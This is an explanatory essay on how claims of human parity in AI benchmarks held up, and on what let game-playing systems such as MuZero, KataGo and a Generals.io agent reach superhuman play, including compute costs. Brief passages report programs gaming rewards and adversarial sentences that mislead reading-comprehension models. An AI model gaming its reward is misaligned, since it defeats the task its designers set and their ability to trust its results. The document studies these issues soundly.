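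Under this scoring, only the newest models, from 2020, were level with the best of the five people. On the 590 categories that are objects rather than animals or plants, people were still 4 percentage points ahead of the best model. The models made up for this on categories like dog breeds, since ImageNet has more than 100 breeds and most people know only a few. Shankar and colleagues also used a second set of photographs, which other researchers had collected by the same procedure as the first. People did equally well on both sets, while every model did worse on the second.

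Kaiming He and colleagues warned in 2015 that their result did not mean machine vision was better than human vision in general. The later study suggests that even their narrower claim was made about five years too early.

### Transcribing telephone calls

Speech researchers measure the word error rate:

(wrong words + missing words + extra words) / words actually spoken

The standard speech recognition test in the 2010s used recorded telephone calls in English. In one part, Switchboard, strangers discuss an assigned topic. In the other, CallHome, friends and relatives talk about whatever they like, and the calls are harder to follow.

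In October 2016, Microsoft researchers announced that their system had matched humans at transcribing conversations (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*). They sent the recordings to professional transcribers, whose error rates were 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome, compared with 5.8% and 11.0% for Microsoft's system.

A few months later, IBM also measured human error rates. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017) reports that the best transcriber, after a second person had checked the work, had an error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard and only 6.8% on CallHome. IBM's system had error rates of 5.5% and 10.3%.

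| | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's system, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's best transcriber | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| IBM's system, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |

Microsoft's system reached a 5.1% error rate on Switchboard in August 2017, matching IBM's human transcriber. On CallHome, IBM's system made about 50% more errors than the best human transcriber IBM tested. Switchboard also made the machines look better than they were, because most of the speakers in its test recordings appeared in the training recordings too. It is fair to conclude that machines matched careful professionals on Switchboard calls but were still clearly behind them on CallHome.

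The first human error rate measured for CallHome was much too high, because Microsoft's professional transcribers were doing their normal job and not trying as hard as people can. Nobody could have known this from the machine's results.

### Reading comprehension

SQuAD, a test from Stanford University, has more than 100,000 questions about passages from Wikipedia. Each answer is a stretch of text from the passage, so a system only has to mark where the answer starts and ends.

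In January 2018, on a reading test from Stanford, Alibaba's system gave exactly the right words for 82.4% of questions and Microsoft's for 82.7%, compared with 82.3% for humans. Several online crowdworkers had answered each question, and the researchers calculated the human score by grading one of those answers against the others. Most human "errors" were disagreements about where the answer ended, such as whether to include an unimportant extra word. A system could therefore raise its score by learning the crowdworkers' habits, without understanding the passage any better.

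The test's second score gives partial credit for overlapping words. Humans got about 91% on it and the two systems between 88% and 89%, so in January the systems had passed the human baseline on only one of the two measures. Google's BERT passed it on both in October.

Jia and Liang had already shown how shallow such reading could be in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017). They ended each passage with an extra sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it. One question was which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the answer in the passage was John Elway. The extra sentence was about a quarterback called Jeff Dean, who had worn jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". A system that had answered correctly now picked Jeff Dean.

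Across 16 published systems, the average partial-credit score fell from 75% to 36%. People's scores fell less, from about 93% to 80%. Jia and Liang tested older systems than the ones that later passed the human score, so the exact figures do not apply to the later ones.

Stanford's researchers then released a harder version of the test, with more than 50,000 added questions that the passages did not answer. A system that had scored 86% on the original scored 66% on the new version. Picking the most plausible phrase from a passage had been enough for the original test, but it fails when the passage doesn't contain the answer. The 2018 systems did match crowdworkers on the original test, but that test didn't measure whether they could recognize an unanswerable question, which is a basic part of reading.

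### Translating the news

In March 2018, Microsoft claimed human parity in translating news from Chinese to English (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*). Bilingual crowdworkers scored each translated sentence without knowing who or what had produced it. They rated the machine's sentences about as highly as those of professional translators, with no statistically significant difference. This does not prove that the translations were equally good, but with thousands of ratings a large difference would have shown up.

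Two groups of researchers re-examined the translations later that year. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk, in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, asked professional translators to choose between the human and machine versions. The translators showed no clear preference on accuracy when they saw single sentences, but they preferred the human version when they saw whole articles. The system translated each sentence separately, so it could translate the same name in two different ways within one article, a mistake that can't be seen in a single sentence.

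Toral, Castilho and colleagues reported another problem in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, which was that about half of the Chinese sentences in the test had been translated from English. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing, which makes it easier to translate back. On sentences first written in Chinese, the human translations were better than the machine's. The researchers also found that expert judges saw a wider gap between the human and machine translations than non-experts did.

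Microsoft's claim was true of its test, in which crowdworkers judged isolated sentences, but it does not hold for a translator's job of translating articles for people who will read them in full.

### Medical images

Doctors are a much stronger baseline than crowdworkers, and by the late 2010s many studies claimed that a neural network could match them at diagnosing disease from scans and photographs. Liu, Faes and colleagues (2019) reviewed this work in *The Lancet Digital Health*, looking at sensitivity (the share of ill patients correctly identified as ill) and specificity (the share of healthy patients correctly identified as healthy).

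The review found 82 relevant studies. Only 25 had tested their program on data from outside the source used to develop it, and only 14 had compared machines and professionals on the same such images. For those 14, the pooled results were:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 87.0% | 92.5% |
| Health professionals | 86.4% | 90.5% |

The 95% confidence intervals overlap almost completely. For sensitivity, they are 83% to 90% for the machines and 80% to 91% for the professionals.

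This is rather weak evidence that the machines matched an average professional. Liu and colleagues took the most accurate result from each study, which may favour whichever side had more versions to choose from. Many studies reported their methods poorly. The doctors usually saw only the image, without the patient's history or earlier scans they would have had in a clinic. The results also average across professionals of varying experience, so they are little guide to how the machines would compare with the best specialist in each disease.

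### Which results exceeded the best humans

The clearest cases of programs beating the best people are in individual Atari games, because record tables show what determined players have achieved. The traffic-sign program beat the best person tested, but the testers had not sought out people who were especially good at reading signs. ImageNet programs had beaten one well-practised researcher by the end of 2015, but they did not beat the best of five trained people until 2020.

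Each claim about Switchboard, SQuAD, translation or medical images was that a system had matched a chosen group of people under chosen conditions. Some of those groups were skilled, and matching them was an advance that could be worth a lot of money. But none of these tests had a human standard like Go's professional ranks, which developed over centuries of competition. When researchers recruited better people or had them work more carefully, the human score usually went up.

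## Experiments on the conditions behind the wins

Games offer a well-tested standard of human performance, a program can play them millions of times, and the rules determine who won. Most of the successful systems of the 2010s shared these advantages and several others, so their success alone can't show which ones mattered. Systems that lacked one of them provide better evidence.

### What the successful systems had in common

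Irpan (2018), who worked at Google Brain, reviewed the successes of deep reinforcement learning, meaning reinforcement learning with large neural networks. He picked out five properties that make learning easier:

- **Nearly unlimited experience.** Most of what a beginner tries fails, so learning by trial and error takes a huge number of trials.
- **A simplified problem.** With fewer options, the same amount of practice covers each situation more often. An early OpenAI bot for Dota 2 played only the opening phase, one against one, with a single hero.
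- **Self-play.** The opponent stays about as strong as the learner. A beginner who plays only champions loses whatever it does, so the results don't tell it which moves were better.
- **A clear reward that the program cannot game.** A program that earns +1 only for winning has to play well to get it. If designers add points for intermediate goals, it may chase the points instead.
- **Frequent feedback.** If designers do add such points, they should come often. The sooner a reward follows an action, the fewer other actions could have caused it.

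Evenly matched opponents help a program learn because the results of their games vary the most. With rewards of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the variance of the result is 4p(1 − p), where p is the chance of winning. The variance is 1 when p is 50% but only about 0.04 when p is 99%, because nearly every game then ends the same way, which leaves the program little to learn from.

Hassabis (2024), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, gives a shorter list. He considers a problem suitable for AI if it has an enormous number of possible solutions, a clear objective to optimise, and either plenty of data or an accurate and fast simulator. In a later interview, *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), he added that a problem would ideally have both data and a simulator. The enormous number of solutions makes learning worthwhile, because a computer can check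 every solution to a small problem, but it does not make learning easier.

Irpan says that none of his five properties is required for success, and that having them does not guarantee it. He trained a network ten times to balance a simulated pendulum, a very easy task, changing only the random numbers used in each run. Three runs failed.

### Learning without human games or full information

AlphaGo Zero became superhuman at Go without training on human games, because self-play supplied as many games as it needed. The poker programs Libratus and DeepStack beat top players without seeing the whole state of play, which showed that superhuman play does not require perfect information. But both relied on counterfactual regret minimisation and, as Irpan points out, neither used deep reinforcement learning. Their wins therefore did not show whether the methods that worked for Go would also work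 without perfect information.

### MuZero's learned model

AlphaZero used the rules of a game in two ways. It practised by playing complete games under them, and before each move it applied them to imagined moves to see where those led. DeepMind's MuZero replaced the rules in the second use with a model that it learned, as Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, explain. The model has three parts, all of them neural networks:

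- **Representation:** s⁰ = h(o₁, …, o_t). This turns what the program has observed so far, such as board positions or screen images, into a list of numbers called a hidden state.
- **Dynamics:** (rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ). This takes a hidden state and an imagined action, and puts out a predicted reward and the next hidden state.
- **Prediction:** (pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ). This puts out a probability for each action and an estimate of the result.

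To look three moves ahead, MuZero applies h once to the current position and then g once for each imagined move. It runs the same kind of tree search as AlphaZero, with 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games, but every position in the tree after the current one is a hidden state.

For training, MuZero picks a moment in a recorded game and feeds the model the next five actions that the program actually took. It then compares the model's predictions with what happened, and adjusts all three networks to reduce

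l = Σ [ error(u, rᵏ) + error(z, vᵏ) + error(π, pᵏ) ] + c‖θ‖², summed over k from 0 to 5

Here u is the reward the program received at that step, and π is the list of move probabilities that its tree search produced there. In board games z is the final result. Atari games can go on for a very long time, so there z combines the next n rewards with the search's own estimate, ν, of everything after them:

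z = u₁ + γu₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹uₙ + γⁿν

If the model predicts the result badly after five imagined moves, the training changes h and g as well as f. The hidden state therefore comes to hold whatever helps predict rewards, results and good moves several steps later. It doesn't have to resemble a board or a screen. Earlier programs tried to predict every pixel of the next image, which used much of the network's capacity on details that don't affect play. In every Atari game, MuZero outscored the best earlier program that planned with a learned model.

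MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go, with a somewhat smaller network. In Go, it also matched a program using the exact rules even when both had ten seconds per move, about 100 times as long as the searches used in training, so small errors in its learned model apparently did not build up during long searches. Extra search helped much less in Atari games, and the benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the model may have been less accurate there.

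MuZero looked ahead without being given the rules of these games, but it practised in the real game or an exact copy, which supplied every reward and result and the legal moves in the current position. For each Atari game it used 20 billion frames, or more than ten years of play at the console's 60 frames per second. Another version used a hundredth as many frames. It kept old games and searched them again with its latest network, which gave it better targets to learn from without playing more. Its median score was 731% of the games tester's, compared with 2,041% for the full version.

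MuZero's model also predicts a single next state for each action, so it cannot represent a random event such as the roll of a die. Schrittwieser and colleagues leave chance events for future work and say that their method does not directly address games like poker. MuZero showed that a program can plan without being given the rules, at least where chance and hidden information play little part, but it still needed a simulator to practise in.

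### How much practice a simulator provides

If each of AlphaGo Zero's nearly five million training games had taken an hour, as a quick game between people might, continuous play would have lasted

5,000,000 / (24 × 365) ≈ 570 years

The figure for chess is even larger. AlphaZero played 44 million games in nine hours, according to The New Yorker (2019), or about 1,360 games a second. At an hour per game, that many games would take about 5,000 years. AlphaZero passed human players after two hours. If its rate of play was constant, it had played about ten million games by then, which would take more than 1,000 years at an hour each.

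Without a fast simulator, 570 machines could in principle play AlphaGo Zero's training games in a year. For a board game, this would just be wasteful, but the same approach in robotics would mean buying, supervising and repairing 570 robots, which would make many clumsy movements while learning.

### A simulator that was only roughly right

OpenAI tried to avoid this problem by training a robot entirely in simulation. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes how a five-fingered hand learned to solve a Rubik's Cube. Existing software worked out the sequence of moves. The hand had to learn to turn the top face by 90 degrees and to flip the cube to bring another face to the top, without dropping it. An official competition scramble takes about 20 random moves.

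No simulator reproduces a hand exactly. When the researchers sent the same commands to the real and simulated fingers, the joints ended up in visibly different positions. They added simulated tendons and pulleys, then tuned the simulation against recordings of the real hand, which improved performance significantly. But a real cube also stretches, rubs and jams in ways that are hard to simulate.

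The team trained the network in many simulations with deliberately varied physics and appearance, rather than trying to remove every error. As the network improved, the training program widened the range of variation. A network that can handle slippery and sticky cubes, or stiff and loose joints, has a good chance of handling the real hand as another variation. The network also had a memory of recent events, and Akkaya and colleagues found signs that it used this memory to adapt to the particular hand during an attempt.

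The hand solved the cube in 60% of attempts from scrambles that take 15 turns to undo, and in 20% from the hardest scrambles, which take 26. The tests used a modified cube with built-in sensors that reported how far each face had turned, because that is hard to judge from camera images.

The robot hand was well short of superhuman, since people who practise solving the cube one-handed can reliably do it in much less than a minute. It was still a success for training in an imperfect simulator, because the network had never handled a real cube before these tests. It is unclear how much the simulator contributed to the failures, because the hand was also fragile. The team had to redesign parts of it because the tendons kept wearing out.

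### Rare rewards

Montezuma's Revenge has a clear score and a perfect, fast simulator, but its rewards are very rare. If earning the first reward took ten particular joystick actions in a row, chosen from the console's 18, a random player would succeed once in 18¹⁰, or about 3.6 trillion, attempts. The real game is more forgiving because many routes lead to the first reward, but random play still rarely reaches it. MuZero outscored the games tester in most Atari games but scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge.

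Agent57, which received extra reward for exploring unfamiliar situations, scored about twice as much as the tester. So a game need not supply frequent rewards, but without them a program needs some other way to discover what earns points. Go avoids this problem because every finished game has a winner, so even two players moving at random produce a reward of +1 for one and −1 for the other.

Self-play doesn't always have this advantage. Generals.io is an online strategy game in which two players spread armies over a grid and try to capture each other's base. The bases are at least 17 steps apart, and players who move at random rarely reach them. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, found that training at this distance was ineffective at first, so they began with the bases two to six steps apart. They increased the distance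 in five stages, each time waiting until the program could win 60% of its games against a random opponent. This requires a simulator, because nobody can choose where the bases go on the public server.

### The Generals.io agent

Generals.io tests several other conditions at once. Players see only their own cells and the ones next to them, and both sides move at the same time, twice a second. Straka and colleagues trained their agent by deep reinforcement learning from random weights, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. They used no human games, no points for intermediate goals, and no league of past opponents like AlphaStar's. Training took seven days on four graphics processors.

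The agent then played on the game's public rankings for two months and came first in all ten weekly tables. Its main results against other players were:

| Opponent | Won–lost | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| All human players in ranked games | 877–192 | 82% |
| Human players rated 100 or above | 110–48 | 70% |
| Mithraaaa | 189–67 | 74% |
| shimatetsu | 32–18 | 64% |
| zero v3, an earlier learning program | 22–1 | 96% |

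Mithraaaa and shimatetsu shared the highest rating that any human reached during those two months, and the game's community regards Mithraaaa as the best player of all time. The 189–67 score corresponds to a lead of about 180 Elo points and leaves no serious doubt about who was better. One objection to AlphaStar's anonymous games doesn't apply here, since Mithraaaa had plenty of chances to look for weaknesses over 256 games. The 32–18 score is weaker evidence, because an equal player would do at least that well about 3% of the time, or about 6% in a two-sided test.

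The evidence that the agent is superhuman is better than it was for most video-game systems of the 2010s. But Generals.io has only several thousand active players, so its best players have faced much less competition than Go's. The agent also has a perfect memory. Its input includes every place where it has seen an enemy, and the size of the opponent's army and territory over the last 512 turns. Human players have to remember this while moving twice a second.

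The researchers also trained versions with one ingredient changed. These experiments are useful because a finished system cannot show which of its parts were necessary:

- **Points for intermediate goals.** Versions that received them were 150 Elo points ahead after 24 hours of training but only 90 ahead after 48. Straka and colleagues expect the gap to keep narrowing with more training, though they did not continue the comparison long enough to find out.
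- **Learning from fewer moves.** The final agent learned only from the quarter of moves whose results differed most from what it had expected. This halved the cost of each round of training. Versions that skipped some moves in this way ended 150 to 250 points ahead of one that learned from all of them after 24 hours.
- **Averaging the weights.** An average of the network's weights over roughly the last 1,000 rounds of training played better than the latest weights alone, by 65 points on average once training was well under way.

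The results suggest that frequent rewards speed up learning in this game but are not necessary for superhuman play. They also show that deep reinforcement learning can produce superhuman play in at least one game with hidden information, which the poker results had left open.

It used a great deal of practice. Each round of training used about a million turns of play, and the large training runs lasted more than 30,000 rounds. At half a second per turn, that comes to about 500 years, close to the figure for AlphaGo Zero. This was feasible because the team had written a new simulator that runs up to 43 million turns a second on one graphics processor. The team's older simulator reached about 9,000 turns a second on an ordinary processor.

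### AlphaFold

Outside games, DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. A typical protein could fold in something like 10³⁰⁰ ways, so no computer can try them all.

The score came from CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994 in which teams predict protein structures. Its usual measure is called GDT. To calculate it, the organisers lay the predicted structure over the real one and find the percentage of amino acids that are close to their true positions, at four different cut-offs:

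GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

P₁ is the percentage of amino acids placed within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the width of an atom), and P₂, P₄ and P₈ are the percentages within 2, 4 and 8. A prediction that places 40% of the amino acids within 1 ångström, 60% within 2, 80% within 4 and all of them within 8 scores 70, the average of the four percentages.

Hassabis recalls that CASP scores had barely improved for a decade before 2018, when the first AlphaFold made machine learning the main part of the method. DeepMind redesigned it for the 2020 contest, where AlphaFold 2 had a median score of about 92, with a typical error smaller than an atom, and the organisers declared the problem solved.

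AlphaFold showed that data can replace a fast simulator if people have already produced the data. It had a clear score but no opponent, and it learned from 150,000 to 170,000 protein structures that biologists had determined by experiment. A single structure can take years of work. Even at an average of one year each, the training data would represent at least 150,000 years of labour.

Image and translation systems also learned from examples, and most performed close to the level of the people who supplied those examples. AlphaFold could go further because its training data came from measurements of real proteins rather than human judgement. Calling it superhuman is still a little odd, because nobody can work out a protein's structure by looking at its sequence. The relevant comparison is with laboratory experiments, which also supply the correct answers, so AlphaFold can at best match their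 accuracy. Its advantage is speed, since it produces a structure in seconds.

### Where self-play stalls

Self-play is especially suited to two-player, zero-sum games such as Go and poker, but programs that train together can still learn habits that work only against each other. Irpan describes an experiment in which pairs of programs learned to chase and shoot each other in laser tag. When the researchers matched a program with an opponent from another training run, the two no longer played properly, although the runs had differed only in their random numbers. Irpan suspects that this happens when one learner improves much faster than the other and adapts too closely to a weak opponent. AlphaStar's league addressed a related problem.

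A more basic limit is what self-play can teach. Everything there is to know about Go follows from the rules, so a program could in principle discover all of it by playing. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, first released in December 2025, that self-play without outside data cannot produce knowledge beyond the rules of its environment and what the system already knows. They imagine a person who learns programming only by typing commands into Python. This person could learn every detail of the language but would not discover how people have built large, real-world programs.

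Their own system therefore practises on real software. One language model plays two roles, inserting a bug into a program and then trying to repair it. If the bug-writer earned a point whenever the repairer failed, it would do best by writing bugs that nobody could fix. Go has no such loophole, because both players face the same board under the same rules. Wei and colleagues therefore gave the bug-writer a reward that depends on s, the share of repair attempts that succeed. For a valid bug, the reward is

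1 − 1.8s if s is between 0 and 1, and −0.8 if s is exactly 0 or 1

The model gets a reward of 0.82 for writing a bug that the repairer fixes a tenth of the time, 0.1 for one that it fixes half the time, and −0.8 for one that is impossible to fix. Even with this reward, the model given simple instructions wrote trivial one-line bugs, which gave the repairer little to learn from. With more detailed instructions, training raised the model's scores by 10.4 and 7.8 percentage points on two tests of software repair.

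Self-play can work outside two-player, zero-sum games, but it needs more help from designers, who have to invent a reward that keeps the tasks useful and supply material from the real world. The claim that self-play cannot create outside knowledge seems right almost by definition. How much this limit matters depends on the task. It matters less in a game like Go, because the rules imply far more than people had discovered in thousands of years.

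### Which conditions were necessary

Some superhuman systems succeeded without human examples, and others without perfect information, supplied rules for lookahead, or frequent rewards, so none of these conditions was necessary. AlphaFold also succeeded without an opponent, although self-play was important in most of the games. These conditions were convenient, and systems that lacked one usually needed a substitute, such as a learned model or a series of easier starting positions.

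A clear score and a vast supply of experience or data look much closer to necessary, because every superhuman system described so far that relied on deep learning had both. This is weaker evidence, though, since researchers may not yet have found a way to do without them. Tessler replied to Irpan two years later in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works* that new methods had tackled most of the problems Irpan raised. Some needed less experience, and others could learn a reward from people's preferences when nobody could write one down. Learning from preferences makes it possible to train systems for tasks without a natural score, though a program can also learn to exploit this kind of reward.

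Irpan's search for practical uses suggests that both conditions rarely occurred together outside games. By early 2018 he could find only two good examples of deep reinforcement learning in real products, both from Google. One reduced the power used by data centres. Earlier work had shown that a neural network could accurately predict their energy efficiency, so the system probably had a model to practise on. The other designed neural networks and used their accuracy on test data as the reward. It needed only about 12,800 attempts, far fewer than learning Go required, because even a one-percentage-point improvement in accuracy was enough to show that a change had helped.

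## What the systems cost and why laboratories chose games

Go had clear rules and a perfect simulator long before AlphaGo, so technical conditions can't fully explain why only a handful of groups built superhuman systems in the 2010s. The largest experiments were also expensive, and the laboratories that could afford them mostly chose games.

### The computing trend

In 2018, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, better known as "AI and Compute", estimated how much arithmetic went into training well-known systems. Its unit is the petaflop/s-day, the work of a machine that performs 10^15 operations a second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10^19 operations. AlexNet, the image network of 2012, trained on two graphics processors (GPUs) for five to six days, which gives

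2 × 0.00158 × 5.5 × 0.33 ≈ 0.0057 petaflop/s-days

Here 0.00158 is the top speed of one processor in petaflop/s, and 0.33 is the share of that speed OpenAI assumed the training used. Training AlphaGo Zero, the highest point on OpenAI's graph, took about 300,000 times as much computation as training AlexNet, or roughly 1,700 petaflop/s-days. That implies a doubling every 3.4 months. Doubling every two years, the usual pace of improvement in chips, would have produced only a sevenfold increase. OpenAI warned that its estimates could be wrong by a factor of two or three, but an error of that size would hardly affect a trend this steep.

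The largest training runs of the time used hardware that OpenAI thought cost several million dollars to buy. A single run cost much less, because the owner could reuse the machines. Some famous results took very little computation. An early version of the Atari program DQN needed about 0.00003 petaflop/s-days, some 200 times less than AlexNet.

OpenAI later added older systems to its data and found that computing had doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012. The faster growth after 2012 did not last. Carey had already pointed out in *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018) that experiments growing at this rate would soon become unaffordable, and Lyzhov argued in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021) that growth had stalled. The largest training run of 2020, for OpenAI's language model GPT-3, used only 1.5 times as much computing as AlphaGo Zero. Doubling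 every 3.4 months would have produced about a 450-fold increase over the two and a half years between them. Lyzhov also put AlphaStar at about 2 × 10^23 operations, close to AlphaGo Zero's total. AlphaGo Zero therefore used an unusually large amount of computing for its date, and a trend line that ends there exaggerates how fast computing use was growing.

### Why training costs more than play

The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui ran on 1,202 ordinary processors (CPUs) and 176 GPUs. Most of this hardware added little strength. Silver and colleagues rated AlphaGo with different numbers of GPUs, on a scale that put Fan at 2,908:

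| GPUs | CPUs | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 2,181 |
| 2 | 48 | 2,738 |
| 8 | 48 | 2,890 |
| 176 | 1,202 | 3,140 |
| 280 | 1,920 | 3,168 |

A second GPU added 557 points to AlphaGo's rating, while going from 176 to 280 GPUs added only 28. By these ratings, AlphaGo on a single machine was about level with Fan Hui, so the extra hardware may have mattered in their match.

Training used fewer processors than the match against Fan, but ran for much longer. AlphaGo's networks trained on 50 GPUs for about 29 days in total, or 1,450 GPU-days. If each of the five formal games against Fan took three hours, the match used 176 GPUs for 15 hours, or 110 GPU-days. The training figure excludes the computation used to generate 30 million self-play games for the value network.

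The gap was far wider for AlphaGo Zero, which searched for about 0.4 seconds before every move of every training game. If it spends two minutes on each move in a match, 300 times as long, a five-game match takes no more computation than 1,500 training games. Its shorter training run included 4.9 million games. Once someone has paid for the training, anyone with a copy of the network can play at that level cheaply.

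### Rebuilding AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind published its method but not its code or trained networks, so other groups had to repeat the training. Facebook did so in 2018 with ELF OpenGo, which trained on 2,000 GPUs for about two weeks but needed only one GPU to play its matches. According to Facebook AI's *ELF OpenGo*, the system won all 20 games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30, who had unlimited time to think. An equal player would win 20 in a row about once in a million attempts, and the result suggests a true win rate of at least 86%. It also answers the objection that the 60 online wins by AlphaGo's Master version came in quick games, which favour computers.

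Facebook released the code and the trained network. Plaat notes that Tencent, the Chinese internet company, did the same with PhoenixGo, which was also built on AlphaGo Zero's design.

Leela Zero instead relied on volunteers, who donated time on their own GPUs, and the project combined their work over several years. *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) lists it among the programs that reached superhuman strength, though more slowly than KataGo, a program by David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reports that KataGo started from random play, used no human games, and overtook ELF OpenGo after 19 days on about 27 GPUs.

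| Program | Training hardware | Time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero (Go) | 5,000 TPUs | several days | 41 TPU-years |
| ELF OpenGo | 2,000 GPUs | about 2 weeks | 74 GPU-years |
| Leela Zero | volunteers' GPUs | several years | at least 10 times KataGo's |
| KataGo | about 27 GPUs | 19 days | 1.4 GPU-years |

A TPU and a GPU do different amounts of work in a year, so the fairest comparison is between ELF OpenGo and KataGo, which used the same model of GPU. KataGo's training took about a fiftieth as many GPU-hours as ELF OpenGo's. At an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, ELF OpenGo's training would cost about $1.9 million and KataGo's about $37,000.

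Much of the saving came from getting more information out of each game:

- **More games for the same work.** A game has many moves but only one result, so a program learns to judge positions faster from many quick games. Learning which moves to suggest takes deeper searches. KataGo at first ran 600 simulations on a quarter of its turns and 100 on the rest, an average of 225. This gave it about 2.7 times as many games as using 600 every time. It learned move choice only from the deep searches.
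- **More detailed results.** KataGo also learned to predict the final score and who would own each point on the board. After a loss caused by misjudging one corner, a program that sees only the result has to guess what went wrong. KataGo could see which area it had misjudged.
- **A fair trial for odd moves.** AlphaZero added random noise so that its search would try unusual moves, but one bad first impression could end the trial. KataGo guaranteed each move it tried at least √(2PN) visits, where P is the network's probability for the move, noise included, and N is the number of simulations so far. With P at 1% and N at 800, this is four visits. The program then removed the extra visits from its training data unless the move had turned out well.

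KataGo also started with a small network and switched to larger ones as it improved. Some of its methods, including a few hand-designed inputs, were specific to Go, which saved computing but made it slightly less general than AlphaZero. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) puts the training of the latest networks at more than 15,000 GPU-days, about 29 times the original run but still less than ELF OpenGo's.

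In 2026 Eric Jang, a former DeepMind robotics researcher, rebuilt AlphaGo while on sabbatical. He says in *Eric Jang*, an episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, that work that once took a team of DeepMind scientists and millions of dollars now takes "a few thousand dollars of rented compute". He credits language models that write code, one of which designed the data structure for his tree search. But help with coding mainly saves a researcher's time, so the lower computing bill is presumably due more to methods like Wu's and to cheaper chips. The comparison also overstates the savings, because DeepMind's bill included the work of finding out what worked, and the price of the rebuild doesn't show how strong the new program is.

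The original barrier was therefore mostly a lack of knowledge. The 50-fold reduction in computation from ELF OpenGo to KataGo did not come from faster chips, so a small group that knew Wu's methods could in principle have trained a superhuman Go program soon after AlphaGo Zero. With the methods known at the time, training one took thousands of processors. Wu also had the advantage of knowing that the method he was improving would work.

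The cost of training explains why so few groups competed at Go, StarCraft II and Dota 2. It is a weaker explanation for why superhuman systems stayed within games, because Pluribus and the Generals.io agent were cheap to train and also played games.

### Chess as a fruit fly

Games had attracted AI researchers since the field began. In 1965 the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod had to justify spending expensive computer time on chess, and he called the game the drosophila of artificial intelligence, after the fruit fly that geneticists study because it breeds quickly and is easy to keep. Researchers repeated the comparison for decades to explain that chess was simple enough to experiment on and might still teach them about thinking in general.

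Researchers had good technical reasons to choose chess. Claude Shannon, who wrote the first article on programming a computer to play it, pointed out that the legal moves and the goal are sharply defined, and that the game is neither trivial nor hopelessly difficult. But checkers and Go have exact rules too. Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, argues that researchers chose chess largely because of the culture around it. Players had recorded games in a standard notation, which gave programmers a huge library of examples. Chess also had tournaments with procedures for settling disputes, and numerical ratings that let a programmer show steady progress. Many of the early programmers played chess themselves.

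Chess also had prestige, which the Computer History Museum traces to a Western tradition that valued logic and mathematics above bodily, emotional and social skills. That tradition made a chess champion look like a model of intelligence, and AI's founders largely shared this view. Herbert Simon wrote in 1973 that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect.

Games also brought publicity and, later, large prizes. When a ten-year-old beat a chess program, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used the defeat to mock AI. Researchers arranged for him to play a newer program, which beat him, and they publicised the result. Dreyfus had never claimed to be good at chess, and his criticisms of AI did not depend on his skill at the game. A prize set up in 1980 promised $100,000 for the first program to beat a reigning world champion, and the 1997 match between Deep Blue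 and Kasparov paid $700,000 to the winner and $400,000 to the loser. AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol drew more than 200 million viewers, according to Hassabis.

### McCarthy's complaint

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought that competition had spoiled chess as a research tool. A month after Deep Blue's victory, he wrote in *AI as Sport* (McCarthy, 1997) that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time "breeding racing Drosophila", producing some science but mainly very fast flies.

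McCarthy complained that programmers had replaced ideas with computer power. Early chess programs looked only at promising moves, as people do. Programmers dropped this approach around 1969 because the programs sometimes discarded good moves, and searching every move won more games. They also gave up on making programs recognise that a move that had failed in one position would fail in a similar one, so later programs rejected the same moves millions of times. People also divide a position into parts, such as the two sides of the board, and study each separately. McCarthy imagined chess on a board 8 squares by 32. He expected people to play it almost as well as normal chess, but he expected that the usual programs would be unable to search deeply.

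Ensmenger agrees that chess produced little general theory, but he blames the dominant search method more than the game. The method was easy to program and improved automatically as computers got faster, so researchers had little reason to try anything else. By 2011 some of them hoped that Go would be a better test problem for AI research, because full-width search did not work for it.

AlphaGo partly justified that hope. Its policy network picks out promising moves, which McCarthy had said any good Go program would need to do. Against Fan Hui, AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. McCarthy also thought that dividing up the board was "absolutely necessary for Go". AlphaGo's designers gave it no separate procedure for this, though its networks may have learned something similar.

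As a remedy, he proposed tournaments with severe limits on computing, perhaps one second per move on identical machines. ELF OpenGo played on a single GPU, in the spirit of such a limit, but it had trained on 2,000 GPUs for two weeks. A modern version of the rule would therefore have to limit training as well.

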